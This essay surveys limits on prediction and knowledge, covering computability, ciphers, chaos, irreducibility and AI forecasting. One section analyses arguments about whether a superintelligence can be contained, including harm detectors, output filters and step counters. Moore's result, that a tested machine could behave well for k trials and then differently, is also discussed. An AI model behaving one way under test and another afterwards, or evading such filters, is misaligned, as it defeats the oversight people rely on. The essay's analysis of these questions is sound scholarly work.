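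In practice, predicting a protein's shape has needed far less computing than this. Levinthal had suggested that enough data from X-ray crystallography might reveal which local interactions matter most. Researchers collected such data for half a century, and AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, learned from it. In a blind test in 2020, competitors predicted the structures of proteins from their sequences before the structures were public, and many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold relies partly on comparing related proteins from different species, since amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. It doesn't list the possible shapes or simulate the folding. A version released in 2024 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules.

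Work since then has moved beyond predicting single shapes. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft released BioEmu, which generates a sample of the shapes a protein moves between, and an MIT-led group released Boltz-2, which estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. As of 2026, a protein's movements are still much harder to predict than its folded shape, partly because experimenters have mostly recorded proteins at rest. Its function is also harder to predict, because it depends on what else is in the cell. Many proteins have disordered regions, which never settle into one shape, so a method that predicts a single shape cannot describe them.

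These gaps have little to do with Davies's threshold. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many chains of several hundred amino acids, well above 171. The peptide that forms the plaques of Alzheimer's disease has only about 42 amino acids, but it has no single shape in solution, and researchers still disagree about which shapes it takes most often. A chain's length, and therefore its number of possible shapes, is a poor guide to how predictable its shape is.

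### Systems with no structure

Structure made proteins predictable, but not every system has to have it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1949 that almost all possible systems of a certain simple kind have practically none. In a system of this kind, n switches control a lamp, and a rule determines whether the lamp is on or off for each setting of the switches. There are 2^n settings, and the lamp can be on or off for each one independently, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Three switches allow 256 rules, and five allow over four billion.

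Shannon compared the number of rules with the number of circuits. Suppose a circuit has s gates, each combining two on-off signals. A gate can combine them in 16 ways, and each signal comes from one of the n switches or one of the s gates, so there are at most about (16(n + s)²)^s different circuits. For 300 switches and 10^80 gates, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, this is about 2^(5 × 10^82). But there are 2^(2 × 10^90) rules for 300 switches, so nearly all of them need a larger circuit. In general, almost every rule for n switches needs about 2^n/n gates, which is not much better than storing the answer for every setting separately.

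The same kind of counting applies to descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

For such a rule, premise 3 is true in a strong form, because an observer could not even store the rule, let alone answer questions about it. But this matters less for real systems than it seems to, because nobody can build a rule that needs 10^88 gates. Any device an engineer makes out of a billion gates carries out one of the rare rules that a billion gates can handle. A structureless rule that is small enough to build is also small enough to list. For example, someone could fill a memory chip with random answers for every setting of 30 switches, but the chip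 would have only about a billion entries, and an observer could read them all.

It is also hard to prove that a particular system lacks structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Every formal system of mathematics has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, beyond which it cannot prove how long a particular string's shortest program must be, even though nearly all long strings have shortest programs longer than that limit. Similarly, Shannon's argument shows that most rules need enormous circuits, but nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a few gates per input.

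### Searching a black box

A system can also appear structureless because the observer cannot look inside. For example, a safe might have 400 on-off switches and open for exactly one setting of them. The observer can try any setting, but she learns only whether it is the right one. If someone chose the right setting at random, then after 10^100 different attempts her chance of having opened the safe would be less than one in 10^20. To be certain of opening it, she may have to try nearly all 2^400 settings.

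The proof doesn't depend on how clever she is. Suppose she has tried some settings, all of them wrong, and two or more remain. Any of those could be the right one, and the safe would have behaved the same way whichever it was, so she cannot work out from her results which one opens it. If she doesn't know whether any setting opens the safe, she must try every one before she can say that none does. Grover's algorithm would help only if she could try settings in quantum superposition.

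This limit holds only because she can't see inside the safe. There may be only a memory holding the 400 correct positions and a simple circuit that compares them with the switches. With a screwdriver and the right instruments, she could read off the combination in an afternoon. Once she has the circuit diagram, the proof no longer applies, and she faces a version of the lamp problem, for which a fast method may still exist.

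### Structure that an observer can find

The calculator, the protein and the safe with its back removed all have structure that an observer can find and use. Engineers rely on such structure when they prove that a program is correct for inputs they could never test one by one. However, no method is guaranteed to find such structure. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) cites the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which no learning algorithm does well on every problem. Any method that learns from examples has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others, and it fails where that assumption is wrong.

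Neural networks nevertheless succeed with text, images and physical measurements. According to Grosso and colleagues, this is because they strongly favour rules with short descriptions, and data from nature also tend to have short descriptions. If so, their success depends on a fact about the world that the theorems don't guarantee. Shannon's argument applies to a rule drawn at random from all possible rules, and the systems scientists study are nothing like a random draw.

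### Structure that stays hidden

Some systems have a short description that an observer may be unable to find even when she has all the data she needs. Ciphers are the best example. A cipher uses a secret key to scramble a message, and the method of scrambling is usually public. Suppose an eavesdropper has a few blocks of a message in both scrambled and unscrambled form. With a 128-bit key and blocks of the same size, two blocks are almost certainly enough to rule out every key but one. She can check any key in a fraction of a microsecond, but there are about 3 × 10^38 keys, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

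That is far too long for her, but Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, the best observer that physics allows, could try all the keys in well under a second. To defeat every observer by the 10^120 limit, a cipher needs a key of about 400 bits, or 800 if the observer has a quantum computer. Ciphers with 1,024-bit keys exist. If there is no better way to break one than by trying the keys, no observer could work out the key from the messages, even though the system is small and fully described.

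Cryptographers base their methods on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A one-way function takes polynomial time to compute, but for a randomly chosen input, any polynomial-time method has only a negligible chance of working back from the output to an input that produces it. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be such a function for ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could find the primes quickly. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method. Proving only that such NP problems exist might not be enough for ciphers, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy on most of the cases that a cipher uses.

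The evidence for hidden structure is therefore mainly that many capable people have tried and failed to break certain ciphers. This is good evidence, but it is not a proof like the one about the safe. It also doesn't automatically apply to brains, economies or large programs. Cryptographers design ciphers to hide their structure, and a system not designed for that may be much easier to work out.

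### Information that depends on the observer

The older theories of information describe these cases badly, because they take no account of how long a computation takes. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for an observer who has only a limited time T. She looks for a program that runs within T and lets her describe some source of data as briefly as possible. Her description has two parts. One is the program P itself, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The other is the information needed to pick out the actual outcome X, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. She chooses the program that makes

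length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

as small as possible. Finzi and colleagues call the length of this best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and they call the remaining part its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that this observer can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to her. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity.

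The difference between observers is clearest with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a long string of n bits that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed until she found the right one, and the string would then hold only k bits of information for her beyond the generator itself. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the same string has a time-bounded entropy of almost n bits and almost no epiplexity, so it looks like noise despite its very simple origin.

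An observer with limited time may also find structure that an observer with unlimited time doesn't need. Someone who can run the game of Life on a grid of any size needs only its rules, but an observer who can't is better off learning which patterns travel, how fast they go and what happens when they meet. By this measure, the limited observer's best model of the game can contain more structure than the rules that generate it. This fits Blundell's example of the Canada goose, a pattern whose arrival anyone can predict on a grid too large to simulate.

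The theory has some gaps. The theorem about pseudorandom generators assumes that they exist, which nobody has proved. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get longer, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, much slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data. Polynomial time is also a loose approximation of physical limits on computation, since a program that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial. Still, they are right to define the limit by what an observer can extract in the time she has rather than by the number of cases.

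### The part of premise 3 that survives

Davies inferred a large number of operations from a large number of cases, which is not valid in general. The inference holds if complete knowledge means a list of all the cases, if the rule has no structure, or if an observer can only try inputs from outside and wants to find a single special one. It fails for calculators and for the folded shapes of most proteins, which have many cases but also a lot of structure.

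A weaker and much more plausible premise is that some well-posed questions about some systems take more operations than any observer can perform. One such question is enough to rule out complete knowledge of a system in the strict sense. Any ordinary computer can run a cipher with a 1,024-bit key. If that cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe, there is at least one question about what the computer does that nobody could answer from its program and outputs. The four-step argument then succeeds for a very wide range of systems, but the cipher's strength is unproved.

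But this makes the conclusion less interesting. An observer who can't recover a 1,024-bit key may still be able to answer every question she has reason to ask about the computer. Someone who claims that a particular useful question is out of reach has to show that there is no shortcut to answering it, and the number of states the system could be in is not evidence of that.

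## What would unlimited computing still not reveal?

A 1,024-bit cipher can keep its key secret only because trying every key takes too long. An observer who could carry out any finite number of steps could try every key. She could also list the states of any finite system and find out whether any setting lights the lamp. But mathematicians have proved that even she could not answer some questions, and their proofs do not depend on assumptions about speed or energy.

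### The halting problem

The best-known of these questions is whether a given program will ever stop, which is called the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. The usual modern proof has four steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that always gives the right answer. H takes the text of any program, together with an input, and reports whether the program will stop on that input.
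2. She can then write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text. If H reports that it would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that it would run forever, D stops.
3. She now runs D on its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D loops forever. If H reports that D will loop forever, D stops.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

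In *Uncomputability and physical law*, Lloyd (2013) compares this argument to the paradox of the man who says "What I am saying is a lie". He also points out that people can still settle many individual cases. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't identify any particular program whose behaviour nobody can work out.

The "busy beaver" problem shows how far people can get by analyzing programs one at a time. A Turing machine is a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and the problem asks how much one with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, reported that mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine then known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and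 about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

Whether a machine stops is much harder to determine for larger machines. Programmers have built one with 748 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms.

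### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Rice's theorem covers questions such as whether a program ever prints a certain word, whether it accepts exactly one password, and whether two programs always give the same output.

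The proof shows that answering any of these questions in general would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program P stops, an observer could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

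Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has or whether it contains a particular command, which anyone can check. The theorem also doesn't apply to whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, because an observer can run the program for that many steps and see.

Lloyd treats the most concise theory of some data as the shortest program that reproduces them. A scientist could look for it by trying all programs in order of length, but some of them never stop, and she can't always tell which. So no method is guaranteed to find the most concise statement of the laws of physics. If she considers only programs that finish in polynomial time, she can discard any that exceed that limit, and the search becomes NP-complete instead of impossible.

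### Finite memory

Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. Like the row of 300 switches, a real computer that runs without new input must eventually stop or repeat itself, so the halting problem is decidable for real computers. An observer can run two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. If the two are ever in the same state after the start, the program is looping.

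Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that checking a computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. For the halting problem, this exaggerates the memory required, since the check can use two copies of the computer, which need only about twice the memory of one. The real obstacle is time, because a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466, while the very generous Planck-scale allowance for the whole universe was about 10^244 operations.

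A finite version of Turing's proof shows that a question is hard, which a large number of states doesn't prove, as the case of proteins shows. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will stop within T steps. A programmer can again write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker took much less than T steps, the program would have enough steps left to make the prediction wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about T steps, which is no quicker than running the program. The proof concerns the worst case, and whether ordinary physical systems also resist short cuts (a property known as computational irreducibility) is a separate question.

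Undecidable questions in physics also depend on infinity. Lloyd shows that no method can decide, for every quantum system capable of universal computation, whether it has an energy gap. A system has an energy gap if raising it out of its lowest state takes some minimum energy. In his proof, a computation that never halts takes the system through infinitely many distinguishable states. If the system runs for a limited time, the corresponding question is decidable, though still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

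### Programs written to be checked

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern arbitrary programs, but an engineer can choose which programs to write. She might use a language in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins, so every program stops. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network also always stops, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and an observer with enough time could check them all.

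Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteeing that a system stops makes its other properties decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited. Consider a program that takes an even number greater than 2 and checks whether any pair of smaller primes adds up to it. The program always stops, but nobody knows whether it ever answers "no". Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is that it never does. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, some questions about programs that always stop are undecidable.

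Every question of this kind is also decidable, even for unlimited inputs, if the program has no loops and can add and compare whole numbers but not multiply them together. Answering such a question may still be intractable, just as it is intractable to decide, in general, which statements about addition are true.

### Can anyone decide whether an AI is harmful?

In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They granted that programmers might be able to state exactly what counts as harm. Containment would then need a procedure that predicts whether a program R, given data D about the state of the world, will harm people, and that blocks the program if so and allows it otherwise.

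Their proof has the same form as the proof of Rice's theorem. For any Turing machine T and input I, they described a program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The program does harm only if T halts, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem.

The proof is valid for programs in general, but it doesn't show that any particular AI is uncontainable. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine must be able to simulate any other program, and that its input might contain any program. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person can still be contained, so the ability to simulate any program isn't enough. For the proof to apply to a particular machine, the machine would have to be disposed to run an arbitrary computation and then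 carry out a harmful act if the computation finished.

Finite memory makes the question decidable for any real AI. Alfonseca and colleagues consider containment infeasible in practice as well as in theory, but the halting problem does not establish the practical claim. The halting problem also rules out only a detector that makes no mistakes in either direction. A detector that blocked every program it failed to prove harmless would never let a harmful one through, though it would also block some harmless ones.

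Alfonseca and colleagues considered programs written in restricted forms, but rejected them. They argued that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input, which would put it beyond existing methods of proof. But using a general-purpose language does not necessarily make a program hard to verify. A calculator can be written in one, and proving that it adds correctly may be easy. Their point about the world as input is stronger, because it is hard to state in advance which situations a proof must cover.

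Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, or attaching a filter to an existing system. The filter is a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If both the AI and the filter always stop, no output the filter would reject can get out. The main difficulty is writing a filter that recognises harm. The guarantee covers only one output at a time. An AI agent that acts in a loop, using its earlier outputs as new inputs, may never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps.

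Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use phones every day without proof that the software is safe, and that these people are right to be confident in practice. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't determine whether it would be.

### What tests from outside cannot rule out

No finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine if the observer can't see its program, as Edward Moore proved in 1956. Whatever the results, some other machine would have given the same ones and would behave differently later.

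Suppose an observer has pressed buttons on a black box k times and recorded the output each time. Another machine could contain a counter, imitate the first for k presses and then do something else. The observer can't tell from the records which of the two machines is in the box. Testing several identical boxes doesn't help, because the counter only has to run longer than the longest test. Testing faster doesn't help either, because for any larger number of presses there is a machine with a longer counter.

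Moore illustrated the difficulty with a combination lock, a box with ten numbered buttons that opens only after the right sequence of digits. Each correct digit moves the lock to its next internal state, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. All wrong sequences look the same from outside. A box that has stayed shut through a million presses may have a long combination, or it may never open.

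The observer can learn much more if she knows how many states the box can have. If it has at most seven and can be opened, some sequence of at most six digits opens it. With a button that resets the box, she can try all million six-digit sequences to find out for certain whether it opens. More generally, if two machines with at most n states ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n – 1 presses from the start. She can therefore learn everything about the box's behaviour by trying every sequence of that length. The work still grows exponentially, as it did for the safe with 400 switches.

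The tester cannot learn the box's maximum number of states from tests alone. Bekenstein's limit, from physics, sets a maximum, but for a one-kilogram box with a volume of one litre it is about 2^(10^42) states. That is far too many to be useful, so she needs to know something about how the box was made.

Moore also found that an observer who has the complete diagram of a machine may still be unable to discover what state it started in. For example, suppose a machine starts in state A, B or C and has two buttons. The left button flashes a lamp only if the machine is in A, and the right button only if it is in C. Pressing either button puts the machine in A. If the observer presses the left button first and sees no flash, the machine started in B or C, but it is now in A, so no further test can tell her which. Pressing the right button first would have distinguished B from C, but not A from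 B. If she had two copies of the machine in the same starting state, she could identify that state by pressing a different button on each.

### Observers inside the system they study

The physicist David Wolpert studied the limits on what observers can know about a universe they are part of. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) treats observing, predicting, remembering and controlling all as ways of answering yes-or-no questions correctly. Many logical models of knowledge assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. In such a model, anyone who knows the product of two huge primes also knows the primes. Wolpert calls this absurd, and his own definition requires a knower to be able to answer the question.

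Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U. The setup X(u) represents the question put to the device in history u and the way its instruments are arranged. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, "yes" or "no". Let Γ(u) be something the device is supposed to find out, such as whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

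Y(u) is "yes" if Γ(u) = γ, and "no" otherwise.

For example, a forecaster infers the state of the sky if she is guaranteed to answer correctly both when asked whether it will be cloudy and when asked whether it will be clear. The definition is lenient because a device can meet it even with answers that are right by accident.

No device can infer everything. Suppose the quantity to be inferred, Γ, is the device's own answer, Y. The device would then need a setup in which it answers "yes" if its answer is "no", and "no" if its answer is "yes", which is impossible. Likewise, nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" Wolpert concludes that even a deterministic universe could not contain Laplace's demon. Adding a second demon to answer the questions the first cannot doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with its own unanswerable question.

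Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if the setup of one places no restriction on the setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice's answer is "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob's answer is "no". If Bob is right, their answers are the same, and if Alice is right, their answers are different, so Bob and Alice cannot both be right. One device may still be able to infer the other, but in any group of such independent devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

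Infinite computing speed wouldn't remove these limits, because the proofs depend only on which combinations of answers are consistent. Wolpert showed in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that a computer can't be guaranteed to answer correctly even if its input already contains the correct answer. Similarly, a person asked whether her answer will be "no" can't truthfully say "yes", even if she is told in advance that it will be "no".

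In the same paper, Wolpert proved that two computers cannot each accept every yes-or-no question about the other's output. If one computer has N possible outputs, there are 2^N such questions about it, one for each way of sorting the outputs into "yes" and "no". In his model an output includes the question it answers, so the other computer needs at least 2^N outputs to accept them all. By the same reasoning, the first computer would then need at least 2^(2^N) outputs, but it has only N.

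### How much can an observer know about herself?

These results allow some self-knowledge. A program can contain a complete copy of its own text, and a person can correctly predict that she will have lunch at noon. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a speaker announces that she will finish at three and then watches the clock. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can never take into account how learning it will affect her.

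An observer cannot always keep an exact record of her own state. Suppose she reserves a tenth of her memory for a description of the whole. That tenth has fewer possible states than the whole memory, so some different states must share a description. Adding memory doesn't help, because she then has to describe the added memory too. She can still have an exact record if her memory is in a state whose description is short enough to fit.

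One possible objection to Wolpert's proofs is that they rely on specially built questions. Few people need to know whether they will answer "no" to the question they are being asked, and a bystander can find out by listening. Wolpert proves that for every device there is something it can't infer, though another device may be able to. He calls the proofs of his theorems about Laplace's demon "almost trivial" and says their interest is in what they imply. Another of his results guarantees only a small number of failures. If one independent device infers another, and the two have genuinely different conclusions, the inferred device must fail to infer at least three quantities.

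The objection is largely right. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable also uses a specially built program, but Rice's theorem extends the result to ordinary questions about what programs do. Wolpert's theorems have no comparable extension to ordinary questions about the world, but they do describe a situation that arises between rivals. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The players cannot both predict each other's choice correctly and choose accordingly, however fast they think.

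Complete knowledge in the strict sense is therefore impossible for any observer whose answers are part of the system she is studying. This is true even if she has unlimited computing power. The limit doesn't apply to a calculator on her desk, unless someone has wired it to display the opposite of whatever she predicts.

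## Can the future be computed before it happens?

Most forecasters have no effect on what they forecast. An astronomer who predicts the return of a comet doesn't change its path, so she can ignore the paradoxes of observers who predict themselves. But a small error in her measurements can still grow until the forecast is useless, and even with perfect measurements there may be no way to compute the outcome before it happens.

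### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. An error that is δ at the start is roughly

δe^(λt)

after a time t, where e is about 2.718 and λ (the Lyapunov exponent) measures how fast errors grow. The formula holds as long as the error is much smaller than the system. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ. Solving δe^(λt) = Δ gives a forecast horizon of

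t = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

Measuring ten times more accurately makes δ ten times smaller, which extends the horizon by only ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ. The extension is the same however good the measurements already were.

For the solar system, 1/λ is about five million years (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*). At that rate, an error of one metre in a planet's position would grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 130 million years. Reducing the initial error to ten centimetres would extend that time by less than 12 million years.

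Chaos makes prediction hard mainly because it requires very precise measurements. Predicting twice as far ahead takes twice as many correct digits in the starting data. A computer can handle the extra digits without much trouble, but each one requires measurements ten times more precise. The four-step argument is about the number of operations, so chaos is a separate obstacle, which more computing power would not remove.

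### Three black holes

There may also be a limit to how many digits a position has. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) argues that a body's position is uncertain on scales below the Planck length. It describes a system of three bodies whose λ is 0.1681 per unit of time. If the system is as wide as the Milky Way, the Planck length is about 10^-56 of its width. By the formula above, an error that small would grow to the width of the system after about 760 units of time.

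Boekholt and colleagues tested how much precision such systems can require. They simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other under Newton's law of gravity. The bodies usually swing around each other until one escapes for good and the other two remain as a pair. Newton's laws work the same way backwards in time, so after each escape the researchers reversed all the velocities and ran the simulation for the same length of time. A run passed if the bodies returned to their starting positions to about three decimal places. If it failed, they repeated it with a smaller error tolerance, down to 10^-70.

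Boekholt and colleagues did this for 1,212 starting arrangements. About half of the runs failed at roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, and about 1% failed even at an accuracy of 10^–70. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy reduced the share of failures by only about 6%. They then applied the results to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths, so they used the failure rate at an accuracy of 10^–51. They concluded that up to 5% of such triples would need starting positions finer than the Planck length, and called these "fundamentally unpredictable".

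The 5% figure falls within the range of accuracies the simulations covered, so it isn't an extrapolation to finer precision. But it applies only to triples with almost no overall rotation, and the simulations left out relativity. Using the word "fundamentally" also assumes that distances below the Planck length have no physical meaning, which nobody has established.

Even at that scale, some starting points are not chaotic. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) calls a response regular if small disturbances grow more slowly than exponentially. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compared simulations whose starting positions differed by about 1/320 of a Planck length, and still found regular regions among the chaotic ones. A disturbance that small does not change the outcome for a triple that starts in a regular region.

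Statistical predictions also remain possible despite the chaos. When Boekholt and colleagues compared their least and most accurate runs, the same starting arrangement often lasted for very different times before a body escaped, but they found no statistical difference between the two sets of lifetimes. An observer who can't tell when a particular triple will break up may still know what share of triples will break up by a given time.

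### Is there a quicker way than waiting?

An astronomer who knew the starting state exactly might still be unable to finish her calculation in time. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if, in effect, the only way to find its outcome is to go through every step. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he compared the work required to predict a process t steps ahead with the number of digits in t. In the game of Life, for example, a row of three live cells alternates between horizontal and vertical, so an observer can tell which way it will lie after t steps from the last digit of t. But if a process is irreducible and t has seven digits, the observer has to compute at least a million steps.

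This definition cannot be entirely literal. If a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, an observer can make a table of what happens to every possible row of 30 cells over ten steps. The table has about a billion entries and lets her advance ten steps with each look-up. A sensible definition has to allow such savings and rule out only methods whose advantage keeps growing with t.

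Wolfram's best-known examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Matthew Cook, then Wolfram's assistant, proved that one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from the right pattern. The finite version of Turing's argument then implies that no method can predict the outcome of every starting pattern much faster than running the rule, apart from the overhead of translating programs into patterns. This is a worst-case result, and some patterns are easy to predict, such as a row of 0s, which never changes.

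Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible when they wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Wolfram's claim that most complex-looking rules are irreducible is a hypothesis based on computer experiments. He extended it to nature with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that even systems with very simple rules can be as computationally sophisticated as any other. He argued in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?* (2009) that an observer can take a shortcut in predicting a system only if she is computationally more sophisticated than it is, which she often won't be if the principle is true.

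The principle is not a theorem, and patterns that look complicated are weak evidence for it. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are 1, and 0 otherwise. From a random start, the pattern looks random at every later step. But an observer can jump ahead 2^k steps by applying the same rule to the cell itself and the two cells 2^k places away. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so she can advance a million steps in seven jumps. If another rule had an equally good shortcut that nobody had noticed, it would look irreducible.

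Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but an observer may be able to run those steps faster than the system does. If someone plays the Game of Life by moving counters on a small board once a minute, a laptop can compute a year of her moves in seconds, even if there is no shortcut for predicting the pattern. Exact prediction becomes impossible in practice only when the system is too large or too fast for any available computer to stay ahead of it.

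### Asking a coarser question

Israeli and Goldenfeld objected mainly that scientists seldom want every detail. A physical theory is usually accurate only down to a certain scale, so predictions below that scale have little value. For example, dividing the width of the grid by the speed of Blundell's Canada goose gives the goose's arrival time, 4 × 10^12 steps. A computer simulating the whole flight would have to update 10^24 cells at every step, or about 4 × 10^36 updates in all. That is too many for the world's present computers, but Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical limit, would finish in well under a second.

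The coarse description, which tracks whole patterns instead of individual cells, fails when patterns collide. In Blundell's examples, two travelling patterns may destroy each other, produce two smaller patterns that move away diagonally, or leave a single pattern that repeats every three steps. He suggests tracking whole patterns while they travel freely, computing the collision cell by cell, and then returning to whole patterns.

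Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions systematically. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single new value. This succeeded if the new values followed their own rule, so that running the original automaton and then grouping its cells gave the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 elementary rules.

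The cellular automaton rule 146 produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a group the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups follow rule 128, under which a 1 remains only if both its neighbours are also 1. Any finite stretch of 1s therefore shrinks from both ends until it disappears. An observer can predict this without knowing what individual cells will do.

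Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for rule 110 was less informative. They found that the rule never produces the sequence 01010, so the sequence can only be present at the start. If a block of five cells has the value 1 when it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise, every block is 0 after one coarse step. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it. They also described an automaton in which each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are predictable, but only because they are independent of the letters.

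Israeli and Goldenfeld proved that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that these are the features people care about. Rule 146, their more useful example, may not be irreducible. They also couldn't tell whether the 16 rules they couldn't simplify had no coarser description or just needed larger blocks of cells. Wolfram also expects the universe to have some reducible features, which physicists describe with simple laws. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often the features people want to predict are reducible.

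### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a good test because forecasters want to know both the details and the broad pattern. The atmosphere has about 10^44 molecules. Simulating two weeks of weather, with a thousand operations per molecule every 10^-15 seconds, would take about 10^68 operations, far below the 10^120 limit. But nobody could measure the starting positions of all the molecules, so forecasters work with averages over many cubic kilometres of air.

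For decades most meteorologists have believed that they cannot predict the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) explains that forecasts beyond that point can indicate only how conditions may change from week to week. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite later work that extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days by using starting data ten times more accurate than today's.

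The mathematician and meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the limit might be absolute. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system, and they spread to the larger features. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement gained five days and each later one gained half as much as the last, the total gain could never exceed ten days. In this strong form of the butterfly effect, even arbitrarily small errors ruin the forecast after a fixed time. Simple exponential growth has no such limit, since each extra digit of accuracy extends the forecast by the same amount, 2.3/λ.

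### AI forecasts and a longer horizon

AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather have changed forecasting. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours or day, and apply this repeatedly to make longer forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computing. An earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would need 10^30 years of records assumed that forecasters would search for a day almost identical to today. As with proteins, the number of possible cases was a poor guide to the difficulty of forecasting.

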